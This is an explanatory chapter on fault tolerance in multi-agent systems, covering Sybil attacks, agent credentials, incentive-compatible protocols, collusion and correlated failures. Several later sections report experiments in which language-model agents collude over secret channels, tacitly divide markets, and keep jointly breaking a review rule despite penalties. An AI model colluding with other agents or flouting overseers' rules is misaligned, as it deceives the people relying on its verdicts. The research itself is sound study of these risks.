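> (f + 1)(d + 1)

values. Mathematicians have proved that this many are enough for up to eight coordinates, and for more than eight it depends on an unproved conjecture. Tolerating one faulty robot takes six positions on a map and eight in three-dimensional space. With a thousand coordinates it would take at least 2,002 values, and agents that share the parameters of a neural network during training may exchange far longer lists.

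Computing a safe point is also slow in practice. A fast approximate method exists, but the number of values it needs roughly doubles with each added coordinate. With eight coordinates and one faulty agent, it needs 257 values instead of 18. Filtering each coordinate separately avoids these problems and requires no more agents than agreeing on a single number, so it is the practical choice whenever any combination of acceptable coordinates is acceptable.

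## What happens when anyone can join under many names?

Ten honest agents can withstand four faulty ones, since n is then 14 and 3f + 1 is 13, but not five, since n is then 15 and 3f + 1 is 16. If each faulty agent is a computer that somebody had to buy, adding a fifth costs money. On a network with free registration, one person can add a fifth account, or hundreds more, for free. Recruiting more honest agents barely helps, because a million of them can withstand only 499,999 hostile accounts, and a short script can register more than that.

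In a *Sybil attack*, one participant joins under many identities to gain more than its share of votes. All the limits on f so far assume a known list of members with one name each. A PBFT replica can't wait for n − f approvals if it doesn't know n. The averaging filter is vulnerable too, because a hostile neighbor with two names counts as two faulty agents. Signatures don't help, because they only tie a message to a key, and an attacker can generate a new key for every name.

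### Testing strangers

The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research. The paper favors the defenders by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a known time and that encryption works. An agent can then learn whether two strangers are different parties only by asking a trusted authority, testing the strangers itself, or relying on what other members tell it. Douceur shows that the agent can learn little without the authority.

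Suppose A tests the strangers itself. It has to set a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as two puzzles that would each occupy an ordinary computer for a full minute, with both answers due within that minute. This has two weaknesses:

- An attacker with the power of a hundred ordinary computers can pass as a hundred parties.
- A has to test everyone at the same moment. If it tests one name today and another tomorrow, a single computer can pass both tests, and the attacker can keep adding names forever.

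Storage is a partial exception to the second weakness. A can give each name a large, unique file to store, then keep asking for random excerpts. But the file must take up most of the stranger's disk, which leaves little room for useful work.

Now suppose A also accepts any name that three accepted members vouch for. Once an attacker has three accepted names, the attacker can use them to vouch for any number of others. The attacker can also fool honest members if they run their tests at different times. In a team of ten honest agents, an attacker with one ordinary computer could present one name to three agents on Monday, a second name to three others on Tuesday, and a third name to three more on Wednesday. Three honest agents would then vouch for each name, so A would accept all three. If the team's protocol can tolerate a third of the names being faulty, it could now tolerate only a ninth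 of the parties being faulty.

Douceur concludes that tests of whether names belong to different parties work only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all the names simultaneously, and more parties must vouch for a newcomer than there are faulty parties. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network. He also warns that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organization that allocates addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have undermined this way of identifying computers.

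### Why something has to be scarce

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, prove that no protocol can get around the problem if names are free. Suppose a protocol let 100 agents choose between upgrading and waiting, with up to two of them faulty, and the agents could see only names. Compare three situations:

1. Agents 1 to 99 are honest and want to wait. Agent 100 is faulty and invents 99 names, each of which acts like an honest agent that wants to upgrade. Validity requires the honest agents to wait.
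2. Agent 1 is honest and wants to wait, while agents 2 to 99 are honest and want to upgrade. Agent 100 invents 98 names that want to wait and one that wants to upgrade. Agent 1 receives the same messages as before, from 99 names on each side, so it waits. Agreement requires agents 2 to 99 to wait as well.
3. Everything looks the same as in the second situation, but agent 1 is faulty and only pretends to want to wait. Agents 2 to 99 can't tell the difference, so they wait. But now every honest agent wants to upgrade, so they have violated validity.

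The argument holds even if only two agents in a million are faulty, all messages arrive on time, and the agents have any cryptographic tool they like. But it requires that agents can create names freely. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite an earlier result by Khanchandani and Wattenhofer showing that if each party has exactly one name, a synchronous team can reach agreement without knowing how many members it has, as long as fewer than a third are faulty.

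An open network therefore has to base influence on something that an attacker can't create at will. There are four common choices:

| Basis of influence | What the network assumes is scarce | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Computing power | Buying or renting enough of it |
| Stake | The network's own currency | Buying enough of it, or buying old keys |
| Credentials | Verified people or companies, and honest issuers | Deceiving an issuer, or using other people's credentials |
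| Social graph | The trust of honest members | Winning over a few honest members, who then vouch for false names |

Bitcoin uses computing work. Its members compete to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared record. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden model each unit of computing power as one random draw per time step, so a party that splits its computers among a thousand names gets no more draws than it would under one. Someone with a hundred computers still has a hundred times as much influence as someone with one, but the guarantee allows for this because it assumes a limit on the share of computing power that hostile parties control, however many names they use.

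In a stake-based network, members gain influence in proportion to how much of its currency they lock up. The shared record shows who has locked up how much, so the protocol has a list of members again. But people who have sold their currency have little reason to guard their old keys. An attacker can buy those keys and sign a false history that begins when the keys still gave influence. As with Dolev and Strong's protocol, a signature alone doesn't show when somebody made it. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that every stake-based protocol is vulnerable to this attack if its cryptography runs quickly and gives the same output whenever someone uses it. Expiring keys or calculations that take a known minimum time can prevent it.

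Social-graph methods rely on who trusts whom. In some reputation systems, trust spreads outward from a few members chosen in advance, so a thousand false names gain nothing by endorsing one another until a trusted member endorses one of them. The Ripple and Stellar networks let each participant choose whom to trust. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden note that these designs work only if the honest participants' choices are closely aligned.

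### How much does the protocol know about its members?

Scarcity solves the problem of false names, but members of an open network can also come and go without notice. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden rank four settings by what a protocol knows about who is taking part. The last two columns show what share of the work or stake can be hostile, or what share of the members in the permissioned setting, if members sign their messages:

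| Setting | What the protocol knows | Example | Synchronous | Partially synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Nothing | Bitcoin | Less than half, with high probability | No protocol works, even with no hostile members |
| Dynamically available | A changing list of possible participants, some of whom may be absent | Ouroboros | Less than half, with high probability | No protocol works, even with no hostile members |
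| Quasi-permissionless | A changing list, with every honest member on it present | Algorand | Less than half | Less than a third |
| Permissioned | A fixed list, with every honest member on it present | Tendermint | Less than half | Less than a third |

The failures in the right-hand column arise because nobody can tell an absent member from a slow one. If half of a network's members stop responding, the other half has to continue in case the silent members have left. But the silent half may be continuing too, and the two halves can reach opposite decisions. A permissioned team of ten would wait until seven members approved a plan, but an open network can't wait for a fixed number of approvals because that many members may never return.

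No deterministic protocol in the fully permissionless setting can guarantee that it will finish, even when messages arrive on time. This holds even if the hostile members have only a tiny share of the resources and only crash or delay messages. Bitcoin avoids this result by relying on chance, so its guarantees hold only with high probability. Absent members also make a network slower. In the first two settings, no protocol for state machine replication can be safe and live and also confirm transactions as fast as messages arrive.

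The quasi-permissionless setting is much closer to the classical theory. Protocols like PBFT work there if they count two thirds of the stake instead of two thirds of the replicas. Strangers can join by acquiring stake, but honest members have to stay online for as long as they hold it.

### A million accounts for one person

Software agents make it even easier to operate under false names, because each one can hold a conversation, build up a history and argue for its vote. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million of them. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that it found an exposed database and counted only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

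The numbers behind the average may have been very uneven. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his agent to register a million users. The site's total was just over 1.6 million that week. If that total included Nagli's accounts, he held about 60 percent of the membership, more than any protocol in the table above could tolerate. Moltbook wasn't running a consensus protocol, but its agents voted on posts.

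Giving newcomers little influence doesn't stop an attacker who can create enough of them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a knowledge base that AI agents maintain together, in which each new identity starts with a small minimum weight. The paper proves a limit on how much influence each extra identity can add, but concedes that an attacker can use a program to create thousands of agents and outweigh the established ones. For example, if a newcomer had a hundredth of an established agent's weight, a thousand newcomers would match ten established agents. The paper recommends limiting the rate of registration and charging operators to register.

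### Credentials for agents

Proof-of-personhood systems give each human one credential, usually after checking their biometrics or social ties. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for agents, which have no body to scan and cost almost nothing to copy. The paper says that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct, and suggests that uniqueness might be based on a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator or a deposit of money. A fingerprint seems the weakest of these, since two unrelated operators can use the same model and one operator can use several.

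Most schemes therefore try to identify whoever is behind the agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties each agent to a verified legal entity, so that a new identity costs money and has an accountable owner. This makes an attack more expensive, although a determined attacker could still set up several companies. World, a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, offers AgentKit. Quartz reports that a person can register many agents under one World ID, and each agent can prove to a website that a unique human is behind it without revealing who. A website could use this to allow one vote per person, however many agents that person runs, but an attacker could still pay a thousand people to register agents on their behalf.

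Checking that each credential is genuine is not enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity but are all controlled by one adversary. Another is an agent that keeps its credential after someone swaps its underlying model, so a good record under the old model may be weak evidence about the new one.

These schemes also need an issuer that everyone trusts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends at most one root credential per person, with every agent visibly bound to its owner. It finds that the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but agents that people run on their own machines have no equivalent.

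Visibly binding agents to their owners exposes the owners. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes agent identity as a recurring theme at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that writes many internet standards, and asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for. A scheme like AgentKit is designed to limit this exposure by proving that an owner is unique without naming them. But if two sites can't compare owners, they can't tell when the same person is voting on both.

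### Should a hundred agents count as one member?

Suppose ten operators run one agent each, and an eleventh runs a hundred copies of one model. If the team counts agents, n is 110, and a hostile eleventh operator makes f equal to 100, far more than the team can tolerate. If it counts operators, n is 11 and the team can withstand three hostile ones. To protect against a hostile operator, the team should give the hundred agents one shared vote, because a single decision by their operator can make them all hostile.

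It isn't always clear who the operator is. A hosting company may run agents for a thousand unrelated customers. Giving the company one vote would deprive nearly all the customers of a say, but giving each customer a vote assumes the company is honest and nobody has broken into its systems. Whether to count votes by company or by customer depends on which party the team is worried about.

For machine failures, the answer can be different. A hundred copies of a database in separate buildings are useful even if one company owns them all, because a fire in one building leaves the other 99 running. (Separate operators whose agents share the same errors pose the opposite problem.)

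If the team wants the agents' opinions as evidence, the hundred agents together provide only slightly more than one would. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to the reports a team already has, whoever wrote it. Bara had language-model agents report on synthetic documents and combined their reports as though each were independent evidence. The combined estimate's stated range contained the truth 94 percent of the time with one report on one source, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 reports on the same source, because the range was far too narrow. The problem went away as the number of independent sources rose to 16 with the number of reports held fixed.

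Repeated reports on one source add a little information, since each agent may misread it differently. But the agents' reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72, so under the usual formula for equally correlated errors, a hundred readings reduce the reading error only as much as 1.4 independent readings would.

A team can't reliably find the duplicates by looking for similar reports. Bara tested a method that grouped reports by similarity. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, but a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources shifted it by 0.04. Two agents with independent evidence may write nearly identical reports, and one operator's agents can give a hundred different arguments from a single web page. To tell these cases apart, the team needs a trustworthy record of where each report's evidence came from.

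## What if members are self-interested rather than loyal or hostile?

Suppose A, B, C and D belong to four companies that keep backup copies of each other's files. Each company would like the others to keep its files while it secretly deletes theirs to free up disk space. A company that does this has broken the protocol, so it counts toward f even if it means no harm. If all four do it, f is 4 and none of the guarantees so far apply.

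If selfish members count as faulty, f can easily exceed a third of the members. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) cites research on the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70 percent of users shared no files. But a designer can't assume that everyone is selfish either. A broken computer may do things that no selfish member would, and a protocol that relies only on incentives may fail if even one member is broken.

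### Three kinds of member

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, therefore sort members into three kinds, whose initials give the BAR model its name:

- A *Byzantine* member may do anything, for any reason.
- An *altruistic* member follows the protocol even when it would gain by departing from it. This is what we have been calling an honest agent.
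- A *rational* member departs from the protocol if and only if it gains by doing so. The designer knows its *utility function*, a formula that weighs benefits such as storage against costs such as bandwidth.

A *BAR-tolerant* protocol stays safe and live whatever rational members do to benefit themselves. An *incentive-compatible* protocol also makes following every step the best choice for each rational member. A BAR-tolerant protocol that isn't incentive-compatible might let members take shortcuts that don't endanger the group.

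### A backup service for selfish members

Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service, BAR-B, for groups such as coworkers or students in a dormitory. A trusted authority decides who may join, which prevents Sybil attacks. The design doesn't need any altruistic members.

When A backs up a file, its software splits the file into pieces, encrypts them and sends them to other members, who return signed receipts. If D signs a receipt and later returns the wrong data, the receipt and the signed reply prove that D broke its promise. A shows both to the other members, who all evict D, and D loses its own backups.

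Silence is harder to punish, because A can't prove that D received a request and ignored it. BAR-B solves this with state machine replication. A submits the request to the replicated program, so every member has a record of it. If D's reply isn't on record by the deadline, the other members sign a statement that D failed to respond, which is enough to evict D.

Sending every file through all the members would be slow, so A normally records only a short summary of its request, then deals with D directly. D knows that if it doesn't answer, A will submit the full request, which would make more work for D. In a test with a 2 MB file, this shortcut cut storage time by 40 percent and network traffic by a factor of five.

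The replicated program also depends on rational members, who might skip messages to save bandwidth. BAR-B gives each member a regular turn to propose a command, and a proposal needs the support of n − f − 1 other members. Suppose there are five members, A to E, and at most one is faulty (f = 1), so A needs the support of three others. If A skips a message it should send to B, B stops communicating with A until the message arrives. If D is faulty and also stays silent, A has only C and E, and it loses its turn, which could be worth far more to A than the bandwidth it saved.

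BAR-B needs 3f + 2 members, one more than PBFT, because a proposer has a conflict of interest. If its proposal is late, the other members want to move on, but the proposer wants them to wait. BAR-B therefore excludes the proposer from deciding whether to wait, which leaves 3f + 1 members to make that decision.

Members can't always tell whether another member's message is honest. When a proposal is late, for example, each member has to either report the proposal or say that it never arrived. Saying it never arrived would take a much shorter message, so a member could save bandwidth by lying. BAR-B removes this incentive by padding the shorter message to the length of the longest possible proposal. Members whose timeout messages come too early or too late must also send the others an extra message as a penance.

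Aiyer and colleagues prove that the protocol is incentive-compatible by going through its messages and showing that a rational member never gains by omitting a message, changing it, sending it at another time or sending extra ones.

These protections slow the service down. Each decision took just under 60 milliseconds with five members and 175 milliseconds with 23, while PBFT took 15 milliseconds on less powerful computers. Aiyer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to signatures, which PBFT mostly avoids but BAR-B requires as evidence. The service was still fast enough for backups: a member could store 100 MB in 219 seconds and retrieve it in 90. The data would survive the failure of three of the ten computers holding it.

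### When members collude

BAR-B's proof establishes a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no member can gain by departing from the plan alone. Halpern shows the limits of this with two simple games:

- Everyone picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1 point. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 points each and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, nobody gets anything. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching together.
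- Everyone at a bargaining table gets 2 points if all of them stay. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 point and those who stay get nothing. No group can gain by leaving, but one irrational player can ruin the outcome for everyone who stays.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines a stronger equilibrium that deals with both problems. In a *(k, t)-robust* equilibrium, no group of up to k members can gain by departing from the plan, even if up to t others behave arbitrarily, and those t others can't make members who follow the plan worse off. Here t plays the same role as f. A Nash equilibrium is the case where k is 1 and t is 0.

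The same paper studies a game in which following the protocol may or may not be an equilibrium. Suppose agents A, B and C each hold one share of a password, and reconstructing it takes all three shares. Learning the password is worth 1 to each agent if everyone learns it and 3 to an agent that learns it alone. Not learning it is worth 0.

If the protocol requires everyone to send their shares at the same moment, A does better by sending nothing, because it still receives the other two shares and gets 3 instead of 1. B and C have the same incentive, so following the protocol isn't an equilibrium.

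Now suppose that a trusted mediator collects the shares and deals out new ones in each round. With probability α the new shares reconstruct the password, and otherwise they produce an obvious dummy. The agents can't tell which until they have exchanged shares. If anyone fails to send a share, the others stop for good. If A withholds its share, it gets 3 in a real round and nothing in a dummy round, for an average of 3α. If it follows the protocol, it eventually gets 1. A therefore does no better by withholding as long as α is at most 1/3, and with α = 1/3 the agents need three rounds on average. Two colluding agents have the same chance of success as A alone, since they still need the third share.

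### How many members does it take?

Agents often have no mediator that they all trust. They can replace one with secure multiparty computation, a set of techniques for calculating a joint result without revealing anyone's input. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out how many members this takes when messages arrive on time:

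| What the members have | Members needed | Largest k if n = 10 and t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 2 |
| Private messages, known preferences and a way to punish | n > 2k + 3t | 3 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography and a trusted list of public keys | n > k + t | 8 |

In the last two rows, a member may still gain slightly by departing from the plan. "A way to punish" means something the others can do that leaves everyone worse off than if they had all followed the plan, such as abandoning the password exchange.

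If k is 0, the first row is the familiar limit of n > 3t. Without punishment, tolerating each rational colluder takes three extra members, the same as for a Byzantine member. The threat of punishment reduces this to two, because the colluder has to avoid detection. These limits are for the hardest games, and some games need fewer members. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) shows that the hardest games require n > 4(k + t) when message delays are unbounded.

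### Do members want what the designer thinks they want?

The password protocol works only if whoever sets α knows how much each agent values being the only one to learn the password. If that value is 10 instead of 3, withholding a share when α is 1/3 is worth 3.3 on average, and every agent has a reason to cheat. Abraham and colleagues use t to count both malicious members and those whose preferences are unknown.

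They also assume that members care only about the outcome, not about the resources they use to send messages. *Regret-freedom isn't free* (Wong, Levy and colleagues, 2011) proves that no useful (k, t)-robust equilibrium exists if members want to save those resources, they can't prove that they sent a message, and even one member may be Byzantine. In any useful protocol, some agent A has to send a message before receiving one. Suppose A sends it to D, but D had already crashed before the start. A would have done better not to send it. A (k, t)-robust plan must be A's best choice whatever D does, so this plan isn't robust. *Cheating by Duplication* (2017) cites a similar result by Halpern and Vilaça for consensus among rational agents.

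Wong and colleagues recommend a weaker goal, in which a plan only has to be a member's best choice given what it expects of Byzantine members. For example, it might expect the worst. They illustrate this with a repeated game in which a member receives a benefit b in each round if at least q others send it a message. Each message costs both sender and receiver c. Members stop sending to anyone who has skipped them, and stop sending altogether once more than t members have. If each round matters δ times as much as the one before, this is an equilibrium whenever

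> b/c ≥ (2(n − 1) − (1 − δ²)(q + t)) / δ²

With four members, one possibly Byzantine, and q = 2, the benefit b must be at least 15 times the message cost c if δ is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the game's basic requirement that b be more than 8 times c is enough. In the worst case, a member that skips someone receives benefits only in that round and the next, but losing later benefits is a weak deterrent for a member that cares little about the future.

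BAR-B also assumes that rational members expect the worst. In the example with five members, A sent B every message because D might be faulty and silent. If A were confident that nobody was faulty, it could skip B and still have C, D and E, the three it needs. A team that has gone years without a fault might therefore have less reason to follow the protocol.

### Can a designer limit collusion?

BAR-B assumes that rational members don't collude, and treats any that do as Byzantine. (k, t)-robustness allows collusion, but somebody has to choose k.

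Experiments with language-model agents suggest that k shouldn't be 1. *Colosseum* (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel without asking them to collude. In 58 percent of the models tested, the pair did better than when all the agents shared one public channel. When the instructions encouraged collusion, the figure was 79 percent. These figures count any gain above zero, so some may be small or due to chance.

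Removing private channels may not be enough to prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 played two firms selling the same two products. The firms divided the market without exchanging messages, each withdrawing from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

### What is a utility for a trained agent?

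In BAR-B, the preferences belong to the machines' owners. An owner might alter the software to save bandwidth, and the owner suffers if others delete the backups. A language-model agent chooses its own messages, and its choices depend on its training, its instructions and the conversation so far. Its "utility" could mean its training score, the points mentioned in its instructions or its owner's profit, and these may favor different actions.

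Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested how well points predict what such agents do. Two agents checked programs for bugs, then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing the other's complete log, but the logs were far too long to send, so the agents could comply only by rejecting everything. However, they earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, so accepting usually paid. Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had broken the rule together in two episodes, then changed the conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted after that:

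| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Notice that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never broke the rule together, so the points started the behavior. But most pairs kept breaking it even after the penalty canceled the 10 points for a correct acceptance, so that accepting could no longer earn anything. With GPT-6-Luna, naming the violation made far more difference than the lost points.

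The experiment may overstate how stubborn such agents are. It included only pairs that had already colluded, and they had just four episodes to respond to the penalty. The rule was also impossible to follow without rejecting good work. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete logs, the agents read them and accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

Eviction, BAR-B's main punishment, also worked less well here. When Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy of the same model and kept the rewards going, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs.

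If a designer can't predict how an agent will respond to a penalty, the agent should be counted in t rather than k. With cryptography but no trusted list of keys, the group then needs three more members for each such agent instead of one. The designer could instead penalize the agent's owner, whose preferences are probably easier to predict. Aiyer and colleagues' design ties each member to a real person or organization, so a group using it could add fines or contractual penalties. These would work only if the owner knew how to change what the agent does.

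## What if members fail together for the same reason?

Four database agents can withstand one faulty member, whatever it does, so someone has to estimate how often two or more will be faulty at once. The usual estimate multiplies the agents' failure rates as though their failures were independent. If each agent fails on 1 percent of days, then by this estimate two or more of the four should fail together on about one day in 1,700. Seven agents can withstand two faults, and three or more of them should fail together on only one day in 29,000.

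Suppose the agents all run the same program, and 1 percent of days bring an input that breaks it. They all fail together on those days, whether there are four agents or seven hundred. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which several members fail on the same input for the same reason. He and Yu prove a general version of this for agents that approve actions by vote. If a group of copies is large enough to pass a vote alone, the chance of approving a bad action is at least the chance that something fools all the copies at once, and adding more copies can't reduce that chance.

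### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One remedy is to give the members different programs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and a vote picks the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. It was long used mostly in safety-critical systems because writing everything several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have begun experimenting with the method again.

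By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates of this approach argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, since the vote would catch the errors. One suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. All this depended on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

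In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests.

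They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But they failed together far too often:

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if failures were independent |
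|---|---|---|
| Two | 551 | About 126 |
| Three or more | 704 | Less than 1 |

The expected numbers of joint failures are calculated from the programs' individual failure rates, assuming the programs fail independently. The observed total of 1,255 joint failures was about 100 standard deviations above the expected total, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

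One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when about two would be expected if their failures had been independent, so the students hadn't simply picked up the same bad habits from the same teachers. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees.

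### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment for years. They blamed the result on a "casual programming process", inadequate testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. They cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

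Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote fails when several programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same inputs. The UCLA group had counted faults but hadn't published failure rates, so its results couldn't show that the programs failed independently. Its specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics had tested 20 programs written by a method much like UCLA's, and it had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

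Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. A stricter process might well reduce shared mistakes, but the critics had no measurements showing that it made failures independent. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than many people assumed. They rejected the assumption of independent failures for one small program, but didn't claim that N-version programming was useless.

Voting did reduce failures in their data. A single program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, while three programs voting failed on about 0.004 percent, roughly 17 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about 600 times less often than a single program. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

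### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging this over all the inputs gives the chance that both fail on a random input:

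> E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the independent estimate, the average failure rate multiplied by itself. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input. A variance can't be negative, so the independent estimate is too low unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 2 percent of inputs are hard, and half of all possible versions fail on each hard input, while none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 1 percent, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01 percent of inputs. But on hard inputs both versions fail a quarter of the time, so they fail together on 0.5 percent of all inputs, fifty times the independent estimate. If you see one version fail, you know the input is hard, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 1 percent to 50 percent.

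More versions don't necessarily solve the problem. The table shows how often a majority vote fails if 2 percent of inputs are hard and the rest are safe:

| Share of versions that fail on a hard input | One version | Three versions | A very large number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 60% | 1.2% | 1.3% | Almost 2% |

When most versions fail on a hard input, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Byzantine agreement without a shared board or trusted hardware has a lower threshold for failure, because it usually works only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. If an input defeats more than a third of all possible versions, a large enough team will almost certainly have more faulty members than the protocol can tolerate.

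Even when more versions help, it can take many more of them than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an invented but plausible pattern of difficulty in which no input made more than a tenth of the versions fail and the average failure rate was 0.02 percent. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, while the estimate assuming independent failures was five.

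### Diversity on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every version comes from the same pool of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider what happens if a manager forces the teams to work differently, for example in different programming languages. Each method then has its own hard inputs, and the chance that a version from method A and one from method B both fail is

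> E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. In the example above, if half of the A versions fail on one 2 percent of inputs and half of the B versions fail on a different 2 percent, an A version and a B version never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

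This is possible in theory, but it's hard to know when it is true of a real system. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. It was negative in another experiment, but they call that case contrived because it used planted errors. Different methods may also differ in quality, so a team that adds a worse method for diversity can become less reliable. When two out of three versions must be right, even three equally good but different methods can do worse than one method used three times.

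Forcing people to work separately also has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers. Boeing considered this communication important for preventing mistakes in the requirements, which every version would have shared.

### Ethereum's two bugs

The Ethereum blockchain combines N-version programming with the one-third limit. Its members vote in proportion to their stake, and a block becomes final once members with two thirds of the stake have voted for it. Several independent teams have each written a program that members can run, following the same specification. If a bug stops a program used by members with less than a third of the stake, the other members still have enough votes to finalize blocks. If the affected members hold more than a third, finalization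 stops. If they hold more than two thirds, a bug could make them finalize an invalid block without votes from anyone else.

On May 11 and 12, 2023, two of these programs, Prysm and Teku, became overloaded because both did computation-heavy recalculations when certain outdated votes arrived. Members with more than a third of the stake failed to vote in time, and Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks for about 25 minutes on the first day and about an hour on the second. Members using other programs kept adding blocks, and the network recovered.

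In December 2025, a similar bug affected only Prysm. About a quarter of the votes went missing at the worst point, but Ethereum kept finalizing blocks because fewer than a third were missing. Diversity clearly helped in this second case. In the first, two separate teams had made similar mistakes, so the combined share of their programs mattered.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

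A team of language-model agents can force diversity by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They took the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, and looked at how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
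|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more when they shared a company or underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

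Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. These figures also don't show how often two models get the same question wrong. But matching wrong answers hurt a vote whatever the reason they match, because they can win a majority more easily than scattered ones. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

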